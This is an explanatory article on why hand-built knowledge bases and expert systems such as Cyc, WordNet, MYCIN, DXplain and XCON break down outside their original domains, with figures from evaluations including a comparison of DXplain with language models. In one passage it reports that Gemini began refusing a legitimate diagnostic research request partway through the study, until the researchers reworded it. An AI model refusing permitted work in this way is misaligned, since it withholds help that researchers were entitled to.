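# Why hand-built knowledge bases such as Cyc and WordNet fail outside their original domain

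## What a hand-built knowledge base contains and how it can leave its domain

A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules in a form that a program can reason with. Researchers began writing knowledge bases by hand in the 1960s, some by interviewing specialists and others by writing down what any adult knows. Many worked well on the material their authors had in mind, called the domain, and badly on anything else. A domain includes a subject, a task, a place and a period, and a change in any of these can be enough to make the answers wrong.

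### The working parts

Suppose that the parks department of a town in Vermont wants a program to pick out dead trees for felling. An employee who knows trees writes down a few statements:

- A maple is a tree, and a tree is a plant.
- Tree 14 is a maple.
- Tree 14 had no leaves on 10 July.
- If something is a tree and has no leaves in July, it is dead.

Maple, tree and plant are concepts, and the first line arranges them in a hierarchy. The ontology is the list of concepts and relations, together with the hierarchy that orders them. The second and third lines are facts, and the last is a rule. Each fact or rule is called an assertion. The knowledge base needs an inference engine, a program that derives answers from the assertions. Given a question about tree 14, the engine looks for a rule that could answer it and checks the rule's conditions. The first condition is that tree 14 is a tree.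 Nobody entered this, but the engine infers it because tree 14 is a maple and the hierarchy lists maples as trees. It finds the second condition among the facts and concludes that tree 14 is dead.

The hierarchy saves a lot of writing because a rule about trees applies to oaks and birches once somebody enters them as trees. Any mistake in the rule applies to them too. Users type words rather than concepts, so the knowledge base also needs a lexicon to link the two. "Maple" and "acer" lead to the same concept, while "plant" leads to at least two, a living thing and a factory.

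Such a program has only its symbols and whatever assertions connect them, though readers can easily credit it with more. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the paper that set out the plan for the Cyc common-sense project, gives the example of a medical rule: if a doctor asks a patient "do you have x?" and the answer is yes, conclude that the patient has x. A human reader understands this rule because they know what doctors and patients are, and may add that people lie about some things. The paper then replaces the names with code numbers, so that F083 of A, B and C yields F002 of B and C. For the program, the two versions are much the same. The tree rule is no different, since nothing in the Vermont knowledge base records why a living tree should have leaves in July.

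### Expert systems, WordNet and Cyc

An expert system applies rules taken from human specialists to one narrow kind of problem. The best-known ones date from the 1970s and 1980s. DENDRAL, an early example from Stanford, worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and MYCIN, also from Stanford, advised physicians on treating bacterial infections. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, wrote that such programs often performed very impressively in their own domains, although he had argued since 1958 that programs would need common sense. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described a wave of "unrealistic expectations" and set out to compare it with what projects had achieved.

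WordNet, a dictionary in the form of a network, started at Princeton in the mid-1980s as a test of a psychological theory. Semantic networks were then a fashionable model of how people store word meanings, and Fellbaum writes in *George A. Miller* (2013), an obituary of the project's founder, that Miller wondered whether one could hold the bulk of the English vocabulary. He recruited colleagues, students and his wife to sort nouns, verbs and adjectives into synsets, which are sets of words that share one meaning, such as {pipe, tube}. The synsets can be pictured as a large table with a column for each word and a row for each concept. A word that appears in several rows has several meanings, and words in the same row are synonyms. Links between synsets record, for example, that a maple is a tree or that an engine has a carburettor. By June 1988, WordNet contained over 29,500 words in about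 21,000 synsets, according to Miller, Fellbaum and colleagues in *WordNet* (1988). In terms of the tree program, WordNet is a very large lexicon and hierarchy with hardly any rules.

Cyc is the most ambitious of the three. Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began it in 1984, and it was based early on at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Austin, Texas. It was meant to hold common sense, the knowledge that an encyclopedia assumes its readers already have. Lenat (1995) gave examples in *CYC*: you have to be awake to eat, and if you cut a table in half, neither half is a table. He suggested thinking of Cyc as an expert system whose domain spans all everyday objects and actions. The aim was a domain so broad that very little would fall outside it.

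### Four ways out of a domain

The case for Cyc rested on two complaints about large programs, the labour needed to build them and their brittleness. A brittle program's performance drops sharply, often without warning, on cases its builders did not foresee. McCarthy called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and because they usually failed to detect when a case was beyond their limits. This second failing matters because a program that keeps answering unfamiliar cases with the same apparent confidence can do harm, whereas one that stops and asks for help is only a nuisance.

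The Vermont program can meet unforeseen cases in four ways. It may get a new kind of case, such as a maple that is bare in July because caterpillars stripped it in June, but is still alive. It may get a new task, such as telling the town which trees will shed pollen over a school. Its assertions are still true, but none of them is about pollen. It may go to a new place, such as Melbourne, where July is midwinter and the program would classify healthy, bare maples as dead. Or it may stay in use long enough for conditions to change. The emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees, was found in North America in 2002. An infested ash keeps some of its leaves at first, so rules from 1990 would not flag it while the beetles spread. McCarthy's medical example was Legionnaires' disease, whose bacteria doctors came to understand only after the MYCIN team had finished its program.

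*Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (2023), by de Hond, Shah and colleagues, draws similar distinctions for models that predict what will happen to patients. It separates testing on later data from the same hospital, on data from another hospital, and in a different clinical context, such as children instead of adults. These correspond to a later time, a new place and new kinds of case. The scheme has no category for a new task, which is reasonable because a model that predicts death within thirty days predicts nothing else. Facts about words or trees are not tied to one question, and people do reuse them for other tasks.

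WordNet is the clearest example of a knowledge base used outside its original domain. In 1988, Miller and colleagues expected their database to have practical uses even if the psychology behind it turned out to be wrong. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) still presented the design as inspired by theories of human memory for words. But WordNet became famous for its use in language-processing programs, which have to decide which sense a word has in a text. Fellbaum writes that this use was unintended, and that the team did not know the problem of choosing between senses existed when it released the data.

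Distribution shift is the general name for a gap between the cases a system was built on and the cases it is used on. The term comes from machine learning, where *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as a change in the data between training and deployment. A hand-built knowledge base isn't trained, so the cases its builders thought of or tried out have to stand in for the training data. With that substitution, the standard analysis carries over quite well. In *dashi*, which describes software that looks for such shifts in hospital records, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) distinguish three forms of shift, using X for what a system observes and Y for the outcome. For the trees, X is the tree's appearance in July and Y is whether it is dead.

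In a covariate shift, the frequency of each appearance, P(X), changes, but what it indicates, P(Y|X), stays the same. A caterpillar outbreak is an example. The rule was always wrong about chewed trees, but they had been too rare for anyone to notice. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, as in Melbourne, where trees are bare in July because it is winter.

A prior shift, in which the share of dead trees P(Y) changes but dead and living trees look the same as before, is easier to overlook. It matters for rules that carry a degree of certainty, as many expert-system rules did. Suppose every dead tree is bare in July, and so is one living tree in a hundred. In a neglected park where a tenth of the trees are dead, a bare tree is dead with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92 per cent. In a well-kept park where only one tree in a hundred is dead, the probability is 0.01 / (0.01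 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 50 per cent. If an expert wrote a rule in the first park that a bare tree is dead with 92 per cent certainty, about half the trees felled under that rule in the second park would be alive.

Distribution shift thus describes the cases a system faces, while brittleness describes how it copes with them. Statistical models can also have the trait that McCarthy complained of in rule-based systems. Fernández-Narro and colleagues use "silent failures" to describe statistical models that keep issuing predictions without warning after their assumptions have stopped holding.

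### True entries and missing entries

One might expect a knowledge base that gives bad answers to be full of bad entries. It need not be. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, set out the difference formally. Imagine an ideal knowledge base Kⁱ that contains every true statement about some subject. A real knowledge base K is correct if everything in it is also in Kⁱ. How much of Kⁱ it holds is a separate matter, which they call recall. For a given question σ,

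recall = |σ(K)| / |σ(Kⁱ)|,

that is, the number of relevant statements in the real knowledge base divided by the number in the ideal one. Their example is a small knowledge base with two awards for Marie Curie. Both entries are true, so on correctness it scores 100 per cent. If Curie received 37 awards, its recall on that question is 2/37, or 5.4 per cent.

The effect of a gap in a knowledge base depends on how the program treats missing facts. The same small knowledge base lists Curie as a citizen of Poland but omits France. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever is absent is false, so the program will wrongly deny that Curie was French, even though every entry is true. Under the open-world assumption, whatever is absent is unknown. That avoids the error, but if the knowledge base holds only positive statements, the program can never answer "no".

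Coverage applies the same idea to a task: it is the share of the knowledge the task requires that the knowledge base contains, so it varies with the task. The same Vermont assertions may cover most of what felling requires but none of what a pollen forecast requires. Whether an assertion is true can also depend on the situation. One of Lenat's sample assertions for Cyc was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, and Lenat pointed out that some such assertions are wrong during heart surgery.

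Accuracy is also much easier to measure than completeness. Somebody can check a few hundred entries drawn at random, but nobody can draw a random sample of the entries that are missing. Biologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Razniewski and colleagues explain that this method does not transfer directly, because the second sample has to come from the world, and a sample from the knowledge base contains only facts that somebody has already recorded. Often the full list is not even well defined. A list of Albert Einstein's hobbies would include playing the violin, but it is unclear whether it should include going for walks.

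Researchers usually estimate a knowledge base's coverage by comparing it with something else that people wrote or said. One project that Razniewski and colleagues describe extracted statements from 1.2 million sentences in elementary science textbooks, Wikipedia and dictionaries, and looked for them in five knowledge bases. Under lenient matching, the five contained between 0.1 and 23.2 per cent of these statements. Coverage of what people spontaneously say about everyday concepts was typically 5 to 13 per cent. Programs assembled much of the material in these knowledge bases, so the figures do not measure hand-written work, but they show how far a large collection can fall short of ordinary knowledge.

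Without such a comparison, people discover gaps one at a time, by chance. Princeton's WordNet had gone a long time without an update when McCrae, Rademaker and colleagues (2020) reported on an open-source project to continue it. The 2022 release of Open English WordNet lists tablet (the computer), automation and homework among its new or improved synsets. The tablet computer was bound to come late, but homework and automation had long been ordinary English words, and whatever was missing or wrong in their entries was not fixed until 2022.

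### What it costs to add knowledge

The obvious remedy is to write more, but getting knowledge out of people and into the system takes labour, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The Stanford researchers ran into it with DENDRAL. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN team, the researchers first wrote facts such as the atomic weight of carbon directly into the program's code, and had to change the code whenever a new element or isotope came up. Memory was also scarce, so they put in only what they thought the program would need, and new test cases kept revealing missing items.

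Keeping the facts separate from the code made them easier to edit, but getting them from experts through conversation remained the harder part. A knowledge engineer, who turns what experts say into formal facts and rules, knows far less about the subject than the expert does. The expert, in turn, talks to novices in a vocabulary that is probably too imprecise for solving difficult problems. *Knowledge Engineering* identifies the first stage as the most difficult, when the two must agree on what the concepts are and how they relate.

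The expert and the engineer then repeat a cycle. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change, and the engineer changes them and reruns old cases to see whether anything has broken. If something has, they start again. If not, the expert tries new cases until one goes wrong, and then they start again. The Stanford team had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others. But some experts wanted to see similar rules, mainly to judge how much certainty to give the new one, and sometimes they also had to understand how the program would use it. Adding a rule therefore takes longer than typing it, and the team regarded the slowness of this cycle as one of the main problems in building an expert system.

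Lenat estimated that Cyc had taken a person-century of work by 1995, for roughly a million handcrafted assertions. That is about 10,000 per person per year, or a little over forty per working day.

At Stanford, the loop ended once a substantial number of new cases had raised no problems. The expert ran those cases, and a case the expert would not think of could be among them only by accident.

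## Expert-system rules applied to cases and tasks they were not written for

The Stanford group that built MYCIN expanded it from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978. The program often had to recommend antibiotics before the laboratory had identified the organism. The group published the rules and the mechanism along with tests of the advice, so MYCIN is a good example of how a rule works and where it stops working.

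### One rule and its number

*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives an English translation of Rule 037. The rule applies when an organism has not yet been identified with certainty, is gram-negative (it does not hold the violet dye in a standard staining test), is rod-shaped, and grows in air. There is then "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli.

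The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that expresses how far the evidence supports a conclusion. A value of +1 means the conclusion is certain, −1 means the evidence has ruled it out, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances. The expert who supplied the rule also supplied the number. Doctors could attach their own certainty to an answer by typing a whole number from −10 to 10 after it, which the program divided by ten. Shortliffe chose whole numbers partly to discourage people from reading them as probabilities.

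Suppose the doctor is sure that the organism is gram-negative (1.0), fairly sure that it is a rod (0.8) and less sure that it grows in air (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of these figures as its measure of how well the case meets the conditions, and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Had any condition scored 0.2 or less, the program would have ignored the rule. The team arrived at that threshold by trial.

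Now suppose that another rule, based on other findings, supports the same family with a factor of 0.5. For two positive factors the program uses the formula

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1),

which gives 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74. The 0.5 closes half of the distance that was left between 0.48 and certainty. Taking the two rules in the opposite order gives the same result, and the total can never exceed 1. But the formula has no term for overlap. If both rules respond to what is really one piece of evidence, the total still rises to 0.74. Whoever writes the rules has to make sure that they draw on separate evidence, and nothing in the rules records whether they do.

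### From a question to a prescription

A MYCIN consultation starts from one top rule, number 092. Roughly, under this rule, if some organism needs treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work and choose the best. MYCIN works backwards from there. To find out whether an organism needs treatment, it looks for rules with that conclusion and finds rule 090, under which organisms associated with significant disease do. It then has to determine whether this organism is significant, using several rules. Under rule 038, for example, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body probably is. No rule can infer where the sample came from, so the program prompts the doctor for that information.

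If the doctor types "blood", which is normally sterile, rule 038 applies, then rule 090, and the first condition of the top rule is met. MYCIN works backward in the same way to try to identify the organism. It asks for laboratory results directly, but tries to infer most other things before asking about them. The order of its questions therefore depended on the order of the rules. This annoyed doctors, who expected the basic facts to come first, so the team added a feature that made MYCIN ask certain standard questions first.

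Once MYCIN has listed the likely organisms, it looks up a drug rule for each. The rule for Pseudomonas lists colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin at 0.96 each and carbenicillin at 0.65. These figures are probabilities, unlike the 0.8 in rule 037. They come from Stanford's microbiology laboratory and give the chance that a Pseudomonas sample from that hospital would respond to the drug in a test, so another hospital would have to enter its own figures. MYCIN then checks its first choice for reasons not to give it to this patient, and looks for a small combination of drugs that covers all the likely organisms.

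### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN gave good advice in the test that Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) report in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. The ten had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial cases. Five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for all ten patients from written summaries. The researchers ran MYCIN on the same summaries and added the treatment each patient had received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions graded the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

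The specialists found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65 per cent. The faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent and the best of them reached 62.5. The resident scored 45 and the student 30. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism, while two of the five faculty members missed one each. The doctors who had treated the patients missed none either, but they prescribed more heavily. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those a single drug or none would have been enough.

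Ten cases are a small sample, and a lead of two ratings out of 80 over the best faculty member means little. The result is still strong for a 1970s program, and the critics of expert systems did not dispute it. McCarthy wrote that MYCIN, used as intended, did better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. The team had also already extended MYCIN once, from blood infections to meningitis, so the complaint that expert systems are hard to take beyond their original scope needs qualifying. Its builders could extend it to a related disease, where the task was still to choose a drug and the evidence was still cultures, symptoms and laboratory tests.

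Every patient in the MYCIN trial had infectious meningitis, because the physician who chose the records selected only those cases. The trial included no patients whose headaches came from a migraine or a tumour, so it measured how well MYCIN prescribed once someone else had established that the case was within its domain.

### Conditions nobody wrote down

Rule 037 lists the features that separate one family of bacteria from the other bacteria its authors had in mind. It does not include the conditions that the sample came from a human and that the tubes were not mixed up. The experts had no reason to include these conditions, because they held in every case the experts discussed and so could not help tell cases apart.

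In symbols, the rule is A & B & C → D, where A, B and C are the conditions and D is the conclusion. The expert believes something closer to A & B & C & U → D, where U stands for everything that was true of all the cases being considered. The two versions give the same answers as long as U holds, so rerunning old cases, which was how the Stanford team checked each change, can't reveal that U is missing. When a case meets A, B and C but not U, the rule still applies, with the same certainty factor.

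MYCIN had one safeguard, which was to check whether it recognized a doctor's answer. If the answer was not among those it expected, it looked for a synonym and then for a spelling mistake, and if it found neither, it displayed some sample answers and asked again. This is why, as McCarthy noted, entering a newly discovered bacterium produced only the reply "unrecognized response". But the check caught only unfamiliar words, so it missed any strange case that the doctor could describe in familiar ones. In 1975 the program had only 65 clinical parameters for describing a case, such as the patient's age or the site of a culture, and Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption at present" that these covered everything of clinical relevance.

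In McCarthy's example, a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks ended. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid through diarrhoea, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid.

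Arguably, no rule went wrong in the cholera case, since tetracycline is a reasonable answer to the question of which antibiotic to give. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but McCarthy pointed out that it lacked illness and death, so the program could not represent that a patient might die before the drug took effect. The unstated assumption is that choosing the right antibiotic is the main problem, which is safer to assume for the infections the MYCIN team had in mind than for cholera.

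A doctor would fill this gap without noticing it. McCarthy thought MYCIN worked reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some and understood the program's limits. He asked experts in the field whether it would be right to sell MYCIN to doctors on cassettes. Some said yes, if someone kept it up to date. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments because it could not detect its own limits.

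*Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a paper from Cycorp, the company that took over the Cyc project, retells an example used by Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha. A user consults a skin-disease program about a 1969 Chevrolet. When prompted, the user reports reddish-brown spots on the body, with no more on the trunk than elsewhere, and the program diagnoses measles. The error arises because nobody wrote down the condition that the patient must be a living thing. The user's answers are all true, and a vocabulary check would find nothing wrong because American cars have both a body and a trunk.

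Alongside the Chevrolet example, Panton and colleagues describe a program that approves a car loan because the applicant has held the same job for twenty years, although the form gives his age as 18. Somebody probably meant to enter two years, or twenty months. A loan officer would see the contradiction at once, but the program only has a rule that counts long employment in an applicant's favour. A similar data-entry error could be much more serious in a hospital, for instance if a typist swapped a patient's age and weight and a program used them to calculate a dose.

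The natural repair is to add the missing condition whenever a case exposes it. Lenat's *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a lecture from the early years of Cyc, works through this repair for the "do you have x?" rule, which treats every patient's yes as true. Eventually a patient lies about insanity in the family, and the maintainer adds an exception for things that people might lie about. Then another wrong diagnosis is traced to the same rule, and the maintainer has to add another exception.

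Lenat's team tried to generate the exceptions in advance with his earlier program EURISKO. It linked the terms of the rule to more general concepts, such as communication, and then negated what those concepts require. Communication requires, for example, that the listener understands and that the speaker wants to be understood. This produced about half a dozen ways for the rule to fail, such as the patient lying or the doctor misunderstanding the answer. Still more general concepts produced less plausible exceptions. Perhaps the doctor was not a doctor, or there were never two people there. The exception for lying is not specific to medicine, and Lenat wanted Cyc to hold that kind of knowledge so that expert systems could fall back on it.

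These stories show convincingly how a rule can fail, but not how often a working system meets such a case, and nobody would normally consult a skin-disease program about a Chevrolet. Lenat also liked to say that MYCIN, asked to help with a broken bicycle, would tell you what kind of meningitis it had. That is a little unfair, because a user could describe a case to MYCIN only by answering its questions, and would first have had to answer a series of them about the bicycle's cultures and symptoms. Lenat and Panton and colleagues were also arguing for Cyc. MYCIN has no record of everyday use from which to calculate a failure rate, since by McCarthy's account it had not gone into practice by 1984.

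### Teaching from MYCIN's rules

Panton and colleagues also complained that the skin-disease program could not help with closely related questions, such as how to treat the disease or how long it would last. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, had met the same difficulty when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The conversion looked straightforward at first because the rules came from specialists, the program could already print them in English, and MYCIN's designers had wanted a form of knowledge flexible enough for uses other than consultation.

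Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes knowledge missing from MYCIN's rules. One rule prevents MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline to children under eight, but it doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug is deposited in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN can withhold the drug without knowing this, but a student needs the reason, if only to judge when the risk to a child's teeth might be worth taking.

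Clancey's main example is rule 543, which concerns steroids. If the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the type is bacterial and the patient is taking corticosteroids, then E. coli is a possible cause with a factor of 0.4 and Klebsiella pneumoniae with 0.2. The rule also names Pseudomonas. It omits the causal explanation, which is that steroids weaken the immune system and bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can then start an infection. It also omits the more general principle that a patient with weakened defences may have an unusual organism.

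MYCIN's rules also left out the method of diagnosis. MYCIN checked whether an infection was meningitis before it checked whether it was bacterial, because the rule's author put the conditions in that order. The author had a reason for the order but did not record it. Other sequences were arbitrary. MYCIN asked whether the patient was an alcoholic before it asked about steroids if it tried rule 535 before rule 543, and it tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. A student who learned this sequence as a diagnostic method would be copying the order of entry. When a user typed "why", MYCIN could show only the rule it was working on and the goal that rule served.

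Even the numbers in the rules were tied to the original task. Clancey found that the certainty factors in causal rules generally reflected both how strongly a finding pointed to a cause and how important it was to consider that cause when choosing drugs. The 0.4 for E. coli may therefore be partly a judgement about the danger of leaving it untreated. That suits a program that prescribes drugs, but a student cannot use the number to learn how likely E. coli is, even though it was entered correctly.

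Some of the knowledge GUIDON lacked had to be worked out for the first time, because experts could not readily supply it. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

Clancey and Letsinger reconstructed MYCIN in *NEOMYCIN*, aiming to represent separately the kinds of knowledge that its rules had combined. They put diagnostic strategy into rules about how to use other rules, which contained no medicine. One such strategy is to ask early about anything that would widen the range of possible diagnoses. The organisation of the possible diagnoses, the links between findings and diseases, and plain facts about the world were each represented separately.

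NEOMYCIN also covered diseases that a doctor might confuse with meningitis. MYCIN did not, and Clancey (1986) judged that its exhaustive search was sufficient for the small set of diseases it covered. A student, however, has to learn when to suspect meningitis. Clancey and Letsinger described the added material as essentially what a person would need to know to use MYCIN properly, which means MYCIN had relied on its users to apply it only within its domain.

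Adapting Mycin to a new task was a bigger change than adapting it to a new disease. Meningitis required more rules of the same kind, but teaching required taking the existing rules apart. This is one group's experience with one program, and Clancey's evidence is a close reading of the rules rather than a trial with students. But the faults he found are specific enough for anyone to check against the rules. Clancey later recalled that in the 1970s he had labelled his printout of them "What Mycin Knows". He had come to think that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

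### Programs for the whole of internal medicine

Other groups built diagnostic programs that covered all of internal medicine. Fewer patients fall outside such a broad domain, so the question becomes how well the knowledge base handles difficult patients within it, and this has been measured.

*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1994) compared DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered each case in the vocabulary that each program's developer provided, and each program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The experts also drew up their own lists.

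The correct diagnosis appeared on the programs' lists in 52 to 71 per cent of the cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19 to 37 per cent of the listed diagnoses were relevant, and the lists left out more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had originally thought reasonable. However, each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but accepted as relevant when they saw them. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. Kassirer (1994) gave the programs a C in the accompanying editorial, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*.

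Because the clinicians chose hard cases, these figures do not show how well the programs would do on ordinary patients. They also cannot be compared with MYCIN's 65 per cent, which is a share of favourable ratings for treatments. The figures combine two kinds of failure, since a program can miss a disease because its knowledge base does not contain it or because it ranks the disease too low. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, scored the two separately on the same 105 cases.

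DXplain is still in use and now has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 clinical findings. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), who work at the Massachusetts General Hospital laboratory that developed DXplain, compared it with the March 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. They used 36 difficult cases that other medical centres had given them more than twenty years earlier. As far as they could establish, nobody had published these cases, so the language models should not have seen them in training. The laboratory had also never used them to build DXplain.

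The researchers gave the language models the text of each case and asked for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. Halfway through, Gemini began to refuse, and they had to reword the request. DXplain cannot read text, so three physicians marked the findings in each case, and two members of the research team translated into DXplain's vocabulary every finding that at least two physicians had marked. None of these five people knew the diagnosis. The table shows the number of cases, out of 36, in which each system listed the correct diagnosis among its first 25.

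| System | Without laboratory results | With laboratory results | In the first five, with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 20 (56%) | 26 (72%) | 14 (39%) |
| DXplain, relevant findings only | 18 (50%) | 23 (64%) | 14 (39%) |
| ChatGPT-4 | 15 (42%) | 23 (64%) | 13 (36%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 (39%) | 21 (58%) | 8 (22%) |

DXplain scored higher than the two general-purpose language models in most comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With 36 cases, only a large difference would have been. The models came close to a medical knowledge base that specialists had maintained for some forty years, and nobody had to translate the cases for them.

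That translation takes judgement as well as time. In a sample of the cases, the three physicians agreed almost completely on what the findings were, but much less on which were relevant. Half of the findings that any of them considered relevant were chosen by only one. Their selection did not help DXplain either; when laboratory results were available, it found the diagnosis in three more cases if it received all the findings than if it received only those the physicians selected. But users currently select the relevant findings, so the program's performance depends partly on a skill that its knowledge base does not contain.

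Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, found a similarly narrow gap between ChatGPT-4 and another specialised program, Isabel Pro, which ranks diseases by searching a curated collection of medical texts. Across 201 cases, including the 36 that Feldman and colleagues used, Isabel Pro listed the correct diagnosis among its first ten 65 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT-4 did so 69 per cent of the time. ChatGPT-4 was less consistent. When Bridges and colleagues repeated a more elaborate prompt word for word, its overall score hardly changed, but the correct diagnosis moved to a different place on the list in more than half of the cases.

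Language models have changed since then, and newer tests tend to leave out the expert systems. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (2025) tested models on 104 complex cases. Claude 3 Opus did best when given only the history and physical examination, putting the correct diagnosis first in 42 per cent of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best when basic laboratory and imaging results were added, with 56 per cent. Researchers at Mass General Brigham ran 21 models on 29 standard cases in 2025 and found that they often handled the diagnostic process badly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (2026). *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (2026) reports moderate agreement between doctors' diagnoses and those of ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Microsoft Copilot. None of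 these studies shows how DXplain would compare with a current model.

Feldman and colleagues' findings about DXplain's own mistakes do not depend on which language models they chose. DXplain's knowledge base included all 36 diagnoses, so none of its mistakes came from a missing disease. In nine cases, however, DXplain did not list the correct diagnosis among its first 25 for any version of the input. At least one of the language models listed it in six of those nine cases.

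In several of the nine cases, the patient had a rare disease but only vague findings such as fever and anaemia, and DXplain ranks common diseases higher when the evidence is weak. One patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain, but none of its classic signs, and a scan recorded in the notes had shown no bleeding. A specialist might well have missed that diagnosis too. In another case, DXplain's profile of cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of the blood proteins, did not include an abnormal protein that the laboratory had found. A patient with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, had had chest pain for three weeks, and DXplain's profile counted a long history heavily against this diagnosis. That weighting suits the typical patient, whose pain starts suddenly and who soon reaches a hospital or dies, but it kept the correct diagnosis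 off this patient's list.

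## Rules when products, hospitals and records change

Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure its computers through the 1980s. The subject stayed the same and the task grew only a little, but Digital kept changing its machines, so a rule that was right for one year's disk drives could be wrong for the next year's. XCON's builders and maintainers published counts of its rules and of how many they changed, which can be used to estimate the work of keeping such a knowledge base up to date.

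### From an order to a set of diagrams

Digital let customers choose their own components, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. An order might include disk drives but no controller to run them. Employees called technical editors found such gaps and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled each machine. Three attempts to automate the job had failed by December 1978, when John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University took it on. The group called its program R1, which Digital later renamed XCON.

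According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the program takes a customer's order, works out which parts to add or replace, and diagrams how the 90 or so components of a typical system fit together. It looks up each component in a database. Stefik (1995) reproduces the entry for one disk controller, which draws 15 amps at 5 volts and can run up to eight drives.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, whereas XCON worked forwards from the order. XCON's inference engine kept the order and the half-finished configuration in working memory. On each cycle it found every rule whose conditions matched the contents of working memory, and applied one of them. If one rule matched all the items that another matched and more, the engine picked the first because it was more specific. Applying a rule changed working memory, so different rules matched on the next cycle.

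Two of the XCON rules that Stefik translates show how one rule can trigger another. Both apply when XCON is assigning a power supply, one is available, and the cabinet has room for it. If there is no H7101 voltage regulator, one rule adds one to the order. The other rule then matches, because there is now a regulator, and puts the power supply and the regulator into the cabinet.

A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. XCON's designers divided the job into six stages and ordered them so that the program rarely had to undo an earlier decision. Cables came last, for example, because their length depends on where the cabinets stand.

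### What fifty test orders missed

McDermott's first version, finished in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, and two thirds of them dealt with special situations.

Digital then tested the program on its 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and Digital began using the program regularly in January 1980. People there expected it to get at least 90 per cent of orders right soon. But from May to the end of the year, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders.

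The reports divided fairly evenly among wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, typing errors in the order, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. The last two were not XCON's fault. If three fifths of the reports concerned the knowledge base, it was at fault in roughly a quarter of all orders. McDermott attributed this to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The orders had also changed. By June 1980 the average order had significantly more components than during the test, so XCON was processing more of the complicated orders that its knowledge base covered least well.

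Factory use also exposed assumptions that nobody had questioned at the university. One of the main reasons for building XCON was to add missing parts to orders. But when a factory received an incomplete order, as happened about 20 per cent of the time, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. XCON's diagrams included the missing parts, so they didn't help the factory assemble the parts it had. The developers changed XCON to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without the components that depended on them. The change took about 50 rules and less than a month of one person's work.

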